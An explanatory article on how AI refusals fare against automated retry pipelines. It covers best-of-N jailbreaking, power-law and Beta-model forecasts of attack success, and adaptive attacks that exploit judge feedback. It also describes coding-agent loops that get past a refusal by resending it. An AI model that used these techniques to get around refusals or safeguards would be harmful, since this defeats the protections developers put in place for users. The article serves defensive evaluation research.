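# AI refusals under automated generate, verify and retry pipelines

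## What a refusal is and what a retry pipeline does

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can produce harmful content, such as working instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer. Developers therefore train them to refuse requests for it. A refusal is a reply that declines a request and withholds the harmful content, so a reply that apologizes and then gives the instructions is not a refusal. People who want the content look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to supply what its developers trained it to refuse.

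A retry pipeline is software that generates an attempt (one request and the reply to it), checks the result, and tries again after a failure. It can repeat this thousands of times. Most discussion of refusals is about a person typing a request and reading the answer. A refusal that nearly always holds in that case may not hold against a retry pipeline. Whether it does depends on how training produces refusals and on what the software does between attempts.

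### How developers train and score refusals

A language model writes its reply one word or fragment of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software running the model picks one. Refusal training changes those probabilities. Developers usually begin with example conversations in which the reply to a harmful request is a refusal, and adjust the model's internal numbers until such replies become more likely. The model then writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and further adjustments favour the kinds of reply that scored well. *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »* (Guillaud, 2026), which summarises an article by the journalist Arthur Holland Michel in MIT Technology Review, describes rewards for refusing dangerous questions and penalties for refusing harmless ones too often. Without the penalty, a model could get every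 reward by refusing everything. Refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, would also make the model useless to someone such as a nurse with a question about overdoses.

Models are usually trained and tested on one request and one reply at a time. This kind of training lowers the average rate of bad replies, but a failure that occurs once in ten thousand replies will rarely appear in training, so training does little to correct it. Larsen (2025) points out in *The Instability of Safety* that the common benchmarks give the model each harmful request once, under fixed settings, and record whether it refused.

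Scoring has become more careful about over-refusal. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a safety index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. One of the index's five component tests checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The company tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local machines without safety filters. A proprietary model's high score can therefore partly reflect its maker's filters. The percentage of requests a model refuses is also not enough to predict whether it would still refuse one of them on the hundredth try.

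### Why the same request can get different replies

The software that runs a model normally picks each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns, because this makes replies less stilted. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one. Because the early words of a reply constrain the later ones, a different pick near the start can turn a refusal into an answer.

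Larsen measured how often this happens by sending 876 harmful requests from two public collections to four open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw). Another language model then labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same label all 20 times. Even at temperature zero, where the draw should play no part, 5% to 12% of requests changed label between seeds. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in how graphics chips round numbers and to inconsistency in the labelling model.

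These figures come from four models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. When a label changed, it often went from refusal to a partial answer rather than to full compliance. Much of the instability came from copyright requests. Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label, which was true of 89% of the copyright requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Full compliance was rarest at the highest temperature, the most random setting, possibly because the replies there were less coherent. The experiment does establish that a refusal is a draw from a distribution, and that the distribution differs a good deal between requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, a single reply matched the verdict from many replies only 92.5% of the time.

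A larger product shows a hint of the same pattern. Guillaud reports that Ryan McBain, a psychologist and health policy researcher, repeatedly asked a leading model the same sensitive questions about suicide, and that it generally refused but occasionally did not.

Wording also affects the odds of a refusal. In Larsen's data, decisions were more consistent for requests containing an obviously alarming word and less consistent for requests of several sentences, though both correlations are weak and Larsen calls the analysis exploratory. Context matters too, because the model computes its probabilities from the whole conversation so far, not just the latest message.

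### The four parts of a retry pipeline

A retry pipeline needs four parts:

- The generator writes the next request. It is often a language model itself.
- The target is the model whose refusals are under test.
- The verifier decides whether the attempt succeeded or failed.
- The controller decides what happens next: another try, a fresh start, or a stop, either because something worked or because the budget (the permitted number of attempts, or the money and time) has run out.

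The attacker is whoever or whatever produces the attempts. In an automated attack, that means the generator, the controller and the person who started them.

Researchers divide the loop in slightly different ways. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into an attacker, a victim and a judge, and treats retrying as repetition of the whole chain. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a test bench for multi-turn attacks, splits the attacker's side further, with separate modules for planning the overall strategy, writing each request, repairing failed requests, evaluating replies and controlling the flow. Researchers can swap one module while keeping the rest fixed, which lets them find out which modules make an attack succeed.

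Verifiers come in two kinds. A judge is a model that reads a reply and rates its harmfulness, either as yes or no or on a scale, often of five points. A task test checks whether the result works, for instance by running a program to see what it does. A judge can rate any text, but it rates only how harmful the text looks. A task test is much harder to fool, but it requires output that can be run or an answer that can be checked. Both kinds make mistakes, which affect what the pipeline achieves.

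Suppose the pipeline's user wants something harmful, X, and the verifier is a judge that scores replies from 1 to 5. In round one, the generator asks for X outright. The target declines, the judge gives the reply a 1, and the controller, with budget left, orders another attempt. In round two, the generator sends a different version of the request. The target discusses the subject in general terms but leaves out the harmful part, and the judge gives the reply a 3. The controller could drop this version, but it has the generator revise it instead. In round three, the target's reply to the revised request contains the harmful part, the judge gives it a 5, and the controller stops. The target withheld X in two of the three rounds, and a benchmark that sent only the first request would have recorded a refusal, but the user still got X.

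### What each side keeps between rounds

By round three the attacker's software has a record of every request, reply and score. The target has no such record, and its weights do not change between requests, so earlier rounds can affect it only if their text is part of the new input.

The caller often decides whether the target's input includes earlier attempts. The sample code in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, keeps the conversation in a list on the developer's side, adds each new reply and sends the whole list with the next request. A caller who empties the list starts a fresh session, in which the target's input contains nothing from earlier attempts. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered a refusal, or to clear the history, because leaving the message in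 place brings more refusals. An attacker has the same reason to start a fresh session.

Zhang and colleagues write the reply at turn *t* as *r*ₜ = M(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁), where M is the target, *q*ₜ is the new request and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the earlier conversation history. In a fresh session, *H* is empty. The company that serves the model may still hold logs that link the sessions, and a stateful defence, which judges a request together with earlier ones, would need such records.

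### Repetition, adaptation and long conversations

"The attacker kept trying" can describe three quite different activities.

Plain repetition means sending the same request again, or random variations on it, without using any information from the failed attempts. The order of the attempts doesn't matter and they can all run at once, which is how Feng and colleagues model them. Repetition can succeed because replies vary randomly and, if the wording of the request varies too, because one version may happen to work.

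An adaptive attack uses earlier failures to change its next attempt, as in the example between rounds two and three. At least some of the attempts must therefore run in sequence, and the verifier's output guides the search as well as showing when an attempt has succeeded. The target may still get a fresh session each time, in which case only the attacker retains information from earlier attempts.

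When a conversation continues in one session, the earlier messages become part of the target's input. They can establish an innocent context that makes a later refusal less likely, and Zhang and colleagues describe several known attacks that work this way. Such an attack does not have to adapt to the target's replies, since some methods write all the messages in advance. Anthropic's advice to clear the history after a refusal suggests that keeping it can also hurt the attacker.

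Real attacks combine these elements, so their published success rates are hard to compare. One method may get more turns, more restarts or a more lenient judge than another. When Zhang and colleagues compared five known attacks using the same judge and the same number of turns, retries, interactions and strategies, the ranking changed substantially. They also found that repeated random sampling from one fixed strategy could rival more elaborate ways of inventing new strategies, so a good part of a seemingly clever attack's success may come from the number of tries. The word "attempt" can also mislead, because some studies count a whole conversation or search as one.

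### When an ordinary coding agent retries

Many retry pipelines have nothing to do with attacks, but they can still get around a refusal without anyone intending it. A coding agent is a program that lets a model edit files and run commands until a job is done. It writes code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, and this loop is most of what makes it useful. If a step in a harmless job triggers the model's refusal training, the model returns a polite paragraph instead of code. The test fails, as it would with a bug, and the software sends the step again. If the third try succeeds, the log shows a job that took three tries.

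The form refusals take makes the mix-up easy. Anthropic lists three forms for its Claude models. When a classifier, a separate filter that scans the reply as it streams out, intervenes, the response is marked as a refusal but otherwise counts as a success, so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss it. When the input fails a check, the caller gets an error code. When the model itself declines, the caller gets ordinary text with no marker, and software can recognise the refusal only by examining the text.

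Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one example of how a developer might decide which failed requests to retry. According to its error guide, it retries temporary faults, such as an overloaded server, up to ten times. If the output filter stops a reply early on, Claude Code resends the request once and reports the block if the filter stops that reply too. If a policy check set up by the customer's own organisation denies a request, Claude Code does not resend it, because "the denial is about the request's content rather than the model". Versions before 2.1.239 could resend these denied requests too.

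Anthropic recommends retrying a refused request on a different Claude model, which will usually respond, because the same model will usually refuse again. This is sensible when a filter has stopped something harmless. But it also means that software may still get an answer from another model after the first one refuses, and a test of the first model alone would miss this.

### Three meanings of "the refusal survives"

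A developer who reports that refusals survive a retry pipeline could mean that the chance of success per attempt stays the same, so the five-hundredth try is no likelier to work than the first. Feng and colleagues assume this in their model, which gives each harmful request its own fixed probability of success and treats every attempt as an independent draw. Plain repetition in fresh sessions fits that assumption fairly well, but adaptation is meant to make later attempts likelier to succeed. Even if the chance per attempt stays fixed and small, the pipeline can eventually get past the refusal, because the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts.

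The developer could instead mean that the chance of any success over the whole budget of attempts stays low, a claim that means little unless the budget is stated. This is usually measured by the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, which is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If a model complies with 3 of 100 harmful requests on the first attempt and has complied with 40 by the hundredth, its ASR@1 is 3% and its ASR@100 is 40%. Feng and colleagues note that most safety benchmarks report something close to ASR@1. The chance of success over the whole budget can stay low even if the chance per attempt rises. If adaptation raises the chance per attempt tenfold, from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, an attacker with 50 attempts still has at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success.

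The developer could also mean that the attacker never gets a usable result. This is probably what most people care about, but ASR@N measures it only as accurately as the verifier does. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, a judge decides whether an attempt succeeded, so instructions that look dangerous but do not work would count as a success for the attacker. A judge may also mark ten partial answers as failures even though the attacker can combine them into something that works.

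## How small failure rates add up over repeated attempts

Suppose that a target complies with one particular harmful request with probability p on each attempt, and that earlier attempts have no effect on later ones. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so:

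chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is roughly N times p while N is well below 1/p, so ten attempts at 0.1% give about 1%. When N reaches 1/p, the chance is about 63%, and beyond that it quickly becomes unlikely that every attempt will fail. To keep the chance of success below 1% over 10,000 attempts at a request, a developer needs a p of about one in a million for that request. Developers can't distinguish that rate from one in a thousand with a benchmark that sends each request once.

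### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of how small failure rates add up over repeated attempts. The researchers' software made small random changes to the text of a harmful request, such as to its capitalization, while keeping it readable. It sent a newly altered version each time until a judge flagged a reply or the limit of N attempts was reached. The 159 requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. People then checked every flagged reply and counted it as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if incomplete.

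With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only 0.6% of the requests succeeded when sent once and unaltered. With 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 41% of the requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and half of them with GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. The attack also worked on requests in images and speech, with random changes suited to each format. The conference version, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), also reports success on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

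Those success rates are now history, since developers have replaced all these models. The shape of the curve has attracted more lasting interest. Hughes and colleagues found that, for many models and over several orders of magnitude, success roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

The left-hand side measures how far the attack is from complete success. It is zero when the attack has succeeded on every request, and when ASR@N is near 100% it almost equals the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded. Under a power law, making ten times as many attempts divides this quantity by 10^b. The success rate keeps rising, but each further gain takes many more attempts than the last. The exponent b was similar for many of the models, while the coefficient a varied a good deal.

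Because the curve is regular, a tester can measure the success rate over a small number of attempts and extrapolate to a larger number. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts on text requests predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but the forecasts were consistently too low when the final rate was high.

### Where the power law comes from

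For a single request, each further attempt multiplies the chance that the attacker still has nothing by 1 − p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. That chance therefore falls exponentially, which in the long run is far faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the best-of-N data and confirmed that the curve for each request fell exponentially, even though the average over all requests followed a power law. The same pattern appeared when language models repeatedly attempted maths problems.

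The average declines slowly because requests differ enormously in p. For example, three requests might have chances of 10%, 1% and 0.1% of getting past the refusal on each attempt. After 10 attempts, the average chance that a request has been refused every time is 75%. After 100 attempts it is 42%, because the first request has almost certainly got through while the third has hardly been affected. After 1,000 it is 12%, nearly all of it due to the third request. Each request's own chance falls exponentially, but the average falls more slowly because the easy requests get through first and leave the harder ones. With only three requests, the slow decline ends by 10,000 attempts, when the third has almost certainly got through too and the average is below 0.002%. For it to continue, there would have to be a fourth request at 0.01%, a fifth at 0.001%, and so on.

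The theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues makes this exact. Let f(p) be the density of requests at each value of p, meaning how thickly the requests crowd around it. Then:

- If f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1) for p close to zero, then −log(ASR@N) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b) for large N.
- Under mild regularity conditions the reverse also holds: if −log(ASR@N) ≈ A × N^(−b) for large N, then f(p) ≈ [A/Γ(b)] × p^(b−1) for p close to zero.

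Here b, C and A are positive constants, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The first half follows because, for small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), and averaging e^(−Np) over the density C × p^(b−1) gives C × Γ(b) × N^(−b).

Average success follows a power law exactly when the share of requests whose chance of success per attempt, p, is below a small value ε is proportional to ε^b. If b is 0.3, half of the requests with a chance below one in 1,000 also have a chance below one in 10,000. Since N attempts usually succeed on requests whose p is well above 1/N, making ten times as many attempts then halves the number of requests that have not yet succeeded.

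Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, was the exception in the best-of-N data. The attack's average success rate against it approached 100% faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack had succeeded on every request within the budget. No tail of nearly impossible requests slowed the average, so the average failure rate fell exponentially, as it does for individual requests.

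*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) proves a more general result that covers both cases. For large N, the share of requests that have produced no harmful reply after N attempts is proportional to N^(−ν) × e^(−μN). If some requests have a chance of a harmful reply arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the share follows a pure power law. If every request has at least some minimum chance of a harmful reply, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. In the paper's experiments, adding text optimized to weaken refusals shifted a small Llama model to this faster decay, while a stronger model stayed close to a power law.

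The reason a list of harmful requests would have a power-law tail is unclear. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who build benchmarks aim for a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to notice and write up a neat power law than a messy curve. If that is right, b describes the list of requests as well as the model. The best-of-N data offer some support for this, since the requests that took the most attempts on one model also tended to take the most on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

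### Forecasting from a small test

Measuring ASR@N at large N takes many attempts, but extrapolating from fewer is unreliable for the hardest requests, which are the ones that matter at large N. One way to extrapolate is to make 100 attempts at each request, estimate its p as the share that succeeded, put that into 1 − (1 − p)^N and average over the requests. A request with a p of 0.3% will fail 100 times in a row about three times out of four. Its estimated p is then zero, which implies it is unbreakable, although at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed with 95% probability.

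The method that Feng and colleagues call SABER (scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk) estimates the whole distribution of chances instead. It assumes that they follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average chance is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many requests sit close to zero. The software counts the successes for each request in the small test and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely, which lets a request with no successes have a p that is low without being zero. For large N the success rate is then:

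ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

This agrees with the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues, because the Beta density near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), so α takes the place of b. A larger α means faster growth in the attacker's success, though one remark in the SABER paper mistakenly says the opposite. Feng and colleagues mostly use a variant that starts from the success rate measured at the end of the small test and takes only α from the fit.

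The paper tests SABER on 12 combinations of three attacks, two targets and two judges, with 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. The paper's introduction gives SABER's average error as 1.25, but the individual results average to the 1.66 in its abstract. In the worst case, SABER predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%, an error of about 6 points.

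Suppose α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in their simulations. At one attempt, the success rate is the average chance, 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. The large-N formula, which does not apply to a single attempt, gives 73% at 100 attempts and 89% at 1,000. If every request had the same 9% chance, the rate at 100 attempts would already be 99.99%. So an attacker who faces a realistic mixture of chances does much worse than the equal-chance calculation suggests, but still succeeds on most requests.

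In the mixture, a randomly chosen request has a 9% chance of succeeding on the first attempt. If the first 100 attempts fail, the chance that the next one succeeds is only 0.4/104.4, or about 0.4%. The target hasn't changed, but these failures make it likely that the request was hard from the start.

### Rankings that reverse

The attack that does better on a single attempt can do worse over many. Feng and colleagues compared the random text changes of best-of-N with an attack that uses a specially trained model to write additions to the request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by one of the judges, the trained attack was ahead at one attempt. The random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 they succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained attack. The trained attack worked often on some requests and almost never on many others, so extra attempts mostly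 repeated successes it already had. The fitted values of α, 0.16 for the trained attack and 0.37 for the random changes, are consistent with this.

Defences can differ in how their failures are spread across requests. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. One defence stopped 99.8% of attempts and another 95.6%, yet the attacker succeeded at least once on 12 requests against the first and 10 against the second. The first defence let through about 20 attempts, spread over its 12 requests, while the second let through about 440, concentrated on its 10. If the second defence's failures had been spread evenly, a 4.4% chance per attempt would have given the attacker at least one success on about 99 of the 100 requests. Judged by the share of attempts let through, the first defence looks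 about twenty times better, but an attacker with 100 attempts per request succeeds on a similar number of requests against either.

### How far to trust the curve

The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption, and Feng and colleagues tested whether their data fit it. Nine of the 12 combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. The three that did not pass had unusually many requests with probabilities close to zero or one. They also warn that α and β are specific to the set of requests, attack, target and judge, so the forecast needs a new fit if any of these changes.

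*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes further problems with fitting a straight line to the power law, as the original best-of-N work did. The points along the curve are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others. Ordinary regression assumes independent, equally noisy points. The power law also holds only for large N. A steep early decline can hide a slower one that takes over later, so a tester who stops early will fit the wrong slope. The paper's method, like SABER a few months later, fits a Beta distribution to the raw counts. It also uses more of the test attempts on requests that have rarely or never succeeded, because for large N it hardly matters whether an easy request has a 25% or 75% chance of success per attempt.

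Biroli (2026) challenges this most directly, arguing in *Escaping Alignment* that there is no fixed exponent. In Biroli's model, the logarithms of the chances follow roughly a bell curve across requests. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than under any power law, and the exponent keeps growing as N grows. In the measurements, it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, without levelling off. Biroli fitted this model and the Beta model to 100 variations per request on two of Alibaba's small Qwen language models, then extrapolated to 10,000. Forecasts of the share of requests still refused were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 with Biroli's model and 1.7 to 2 with the Beta model.

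This evidence is limited to open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and a single list of requests. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which only someone who runs the model can do, although a check that changed characters instead gave the same structure. The main judge also labeled replies harmful too readily. People who audited a sample from one model found that only 14% of the replies the judge flagged were harmful. Biroli repeated the forecasts with stricter labels, and they kept their advantage over the Beta model.

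If Biroli is right, forecasts from a fixed exponent underestimate attack success at large N, because the last requests to succeed do so after fewer attempts than the straight line predicts. The best-of-N forecasts were also too low where success was high, and Feng and colleagues report that SABER's remaining errors are more often underestimates than overestimates.

Biroli also doubts the switch to exponential decline that Halder and colleagues describe, and attributes it to short lists of requests. On any finite list, as with the three requests above, eventually only the hardest request is left, and from then on the average must fall exponentially. In Biroli's data, this point moved to larger N as the list grew. A few hundred requests may not be enough to tell which explanation is right, because a short list whose hardest request has a measurable chance produces the same curve as a whole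 population with a minimum chance. A strong attack would also move the switch to a smaller N under either explanation.

### When attempts are not independent

All of these forecasts assume that each request has a fixed p and that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues state this assumption and note that it excludes adaptive attacks. Simply repeating a request can also break the assumption, to the attacker's disadvantage.

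In the extreme case, all N attempts are effectively the same attempt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found this in their own pipeline, where one attack always produced identical text for a given request and they had set the target's temperature to zero. The 100 replies were genuine, but they differed only because of small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations, so the experiment effectively tested one attempt. The researchers corrected the settings and reran everything. They now recommend that testers count how many of the N replies are distinct, but caution that a filter which returns the same canned refusal each time will also produce identical replies.

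Attempts are often partly dependent on one another. Hughes and colleagues compared 500 randomly altered versions of each request with 500 repetitions of the original. The target model's replies varied randomly in both cases. On GPT-4o, the altered versions succeeded on 56% of the requests, 22 times as many as repetition did. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, they succeeded on 24%, about 3.5 times as many. An altered version that had worked once produced a harmful reply only about 30% of the time, on average, when sent again.

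These two facts fit together if, for a given request, most wordings have almost no chance of working and a few have a good chance. Suppose that one wording in 100 works 30% of the time and the others never do. A random wording then succeeds 0.3% of the time. A hundred attempts with a new random wording each time have a 26% chance of at least one success, as the formula predicts. A hundred attempts with the same randomly chosen wording have only a 1% chance, because they can succeed only if that wording is the one that works. The average chance per attempt is the same in both cases, but the formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it overstates the chance of success with a repeated wording by a factor of 26.

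Biroli counts new variations and repeated replies to one variation separately. A few repetitions of the same variation add nearly as much as new variations do, but further repetitions add less and less. Published figures for "N attempts" can therefore differ a lot depending on what the researchers varied.

Even when attempts depend on one another, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is never more than the sum of the chances of the individual attempts. If a developer could guarantee that no attempt, whatever came before it, had more than a one-in-a-million chance of success, then the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts would be at most 1%. This is hard to guarantee because testers usually measure an average over the attempts they happened to make.

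### A low chance and no chance

Under the Beta model, every request has some chance above zero and ASR@N climbs towards 100%. Feng and colleagues point out that some requests may really be unbreakable for a given attack, for instance because a safety filter always blocks them. They extend the model by giving a share π of the requests a p of exactly zero:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × {1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)}

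The curve now levels off at 1 − π. Some defences are designed to flatten the curve this way, which would help far more than lowering its starting point. If the curve starts lower but keeps climbing, the attacker only needs more attempts.

It is hard to tell from data whether some requests are unbreakable or success follows a power law with no unbreakable requests. If 10% of the requests in the earlier example with α = 0.4 and β = 4 are unbreakable, success is 66% at 100 attempts and 80% at 1,000. A power law with an exponent of 0.24 and no unbreakable requests passes through the same two points. At 10,000 attempts the first curve reaches 86% and the second 89%, a gap of about four requests on a list of 159. The difference becomes plain only at around a million attempts, where the curves reach 89% and 96%.

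Published success curves can also flatten because of how results are graded or fitted. In the best-of-N experiments, the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to plateau, which Hughes and colleagues traced to their grading. The software stopped retrying a request as soon as the judge flagged a reply, so if a person later rejected that reply, the request counted as unbroken even though retries had ended early. They suspect that the attack might eventually succeed on any request, but say this needs testing at much larger N. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, which compares four kinds of attack by the computing power they use, proposes a curve that rises and then levels off. Because this choice of curve assumes the levelling off, the fit is weak evidence that the attacks have a real ceiling.

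In Biroli's experiments, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a success under the stricter labels. Biroli treats their chance of success, p, as unknown but low, because a long run of failures puts an upper limit on p without showing that it is zero. For a bare model, p is probably rarely zero, because a language model assigns every possible next word a probability above zero. If the software samples from the full range of words, no reply is strictly impossible. A true zero has to come from something else, such as a filter that blocks the request every time or a model that lacks the information entirely.

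A defense can tolerate a nonzero p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, as long as p is small compared with one divided by the number of attempts. If p is one in a billion, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, which is negligible for that attacker. Across a billion attempts by all attackers combined, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Kazdan and colleagues note that some AI systems already handle billions of interactions a day.

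## What the attacker gains from learning why an attempt failed

Plain repetition gives an attacker more draws at the same chance of success. An adaptive attack aims for better draws, each likelier to work than the last. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds once the first has failed, and so on. Then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

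If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 15 attempts has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the attacker's overall chance is 72%. When the chance stays constant, a developer can work out the risk from p₁, the first attempt's chance of success, and the number of attempts the attacker can make. When the chance rises with each failure, p₁ is a poor guide to the risk, and the developer has a reason to limit what attackers can learn from failed attempts.

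A higher success rate over several attempts can come from adapting to feedback or from repetition alone. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time within five turns and 35% of the time in one, and credits the difference to adaptation. But if every request had a 35% chance on each attempt, five independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time. Real requests differ in difficulty, so repetition would probably do worse than that. Adaptation may well have helped, but we can't tell how much without a comparison run that had five attempts and no feedback. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), sending unchanged requests several times without feedback succeeded on 50% of the goals, even under the stricter of two checks.

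### What different signals reveal

If the verifier returns only pass or fail, the attacker can drop approaches that keep failing but can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. When almost every attempt fails, each failure also reveals very little, because the attacker could have guessed it. If 1% of attempts succeed, a pass-or-fail result carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

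A score lets the attacker rank its failed attempts and build on the best one. This helps only if higher-scoring attempts are closer to success. But a reply can score well for discussing a dangerous subject at length even when the target is no closer to supplying the harmful part.

Learning why an attempt failed could help the attacker much more than learning only that it failed. For example, an attacker that learns a request failed because of its stated purpose can rule out every untried request with the same purpose. The reason can come from the target model instead of the verifier, since models often explain their refusals. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) tests an attack whose judge gives feedback on several aspects of each failure. With ten queries per request, the attack succeeded on an average of 84.4% of requests across five open models. The average was 72.6% for an older attack,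 Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which uses scores to choose which attempts to develop. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so the richer feedback may not explain the whole gap.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula for the value of such signals:

queries needed ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I

Here ε is the failure rate the attacker will tolerate, and I is the number of bits each query reveals about whether the attack succeeds. If ε is 1%, the attacker needs about 660 queries at 0.01 bits each, or 66 at 0.1 bits. In experiments on seven models from 2024 and 2025, attackers who saw only the replies needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's probabilities for each word needed about a hundred, and those who saw its written reasoning needed a few dozen. The number of queries fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to I for adaptive attacks,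 but not for attackers who merely paraphrased the request until something worked.

The formula can't be a strict minimum in general, although Kaneko and Baldwin present it as one. If a single reply fully answered a balanced yes-or-no question, one query would be enough, but the formula would require seven for a 1% failure rate. The experiments gave the adaptive and non-adaptive attackers different methods as well as different information. The results support the general trend better than any exact number of queries.

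### The same attempts with and without a record

Researchers can separate the effect of better attempts from the effect of more attempts by giving two attackers the same number of attempts and letting only one see what happened in earlier ones. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) did this as part of a larger study of 21 scenarios. Each scenario gives the target a job, a piece of text that the attacker controls, and a rule that a program can check. In one, the target reviews conference submissions and must not accept a weak paper based on forged scores in the author's reply to reviewers. In another, the target is a coding assistant that must not reveal a previous user's password.

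Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, giving nine pairings. Each pairing had five battles per scenario, for a total of 945. A battle lasted up to 15 rounds and ended at the first success. The attacker kept its earlier attempts, the target's replies and the scorer's feedback, while the target got a fresh session every round. The table gives the share of battles the attacker had won by each round.

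| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found only 3 successes. The next two rounds added 32, which suggests that the attacker's attempts improved. If every battle had a fixed chance of success per round, the expected number of new successes would not rise from one round to the next, because the easiest battles would end first. The pace then slowed to between about five and seven successes a round, but the total was still rising at round 15, the limit the researchers set to contain computing costs.

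The direct test used three of the scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as attackers and targets. It compared attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies with attackers that could not. Both had 15 attempts per battle. The attackers that could see this history won 13 of 36 battles, and the others won none. If the history made no difference, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments.

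The size of the advantage is much less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins, so the benefit may depend heavily on the attacking model. Two of the wins are also debatable, because the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Finally, zero wins in 36 battles is compatible with a true win rate of almost 10%.

Without a record, the attacker in this comparison could not learn from the replies. It also could not see what it had already tried, so it may have kept sending similar attempts. In the best-of-N experiments, repeating one wording achieved far less than trying new ones. Testing an attacker that sees its own attempts but not the replies would show how much of the gain comes from variety alone.

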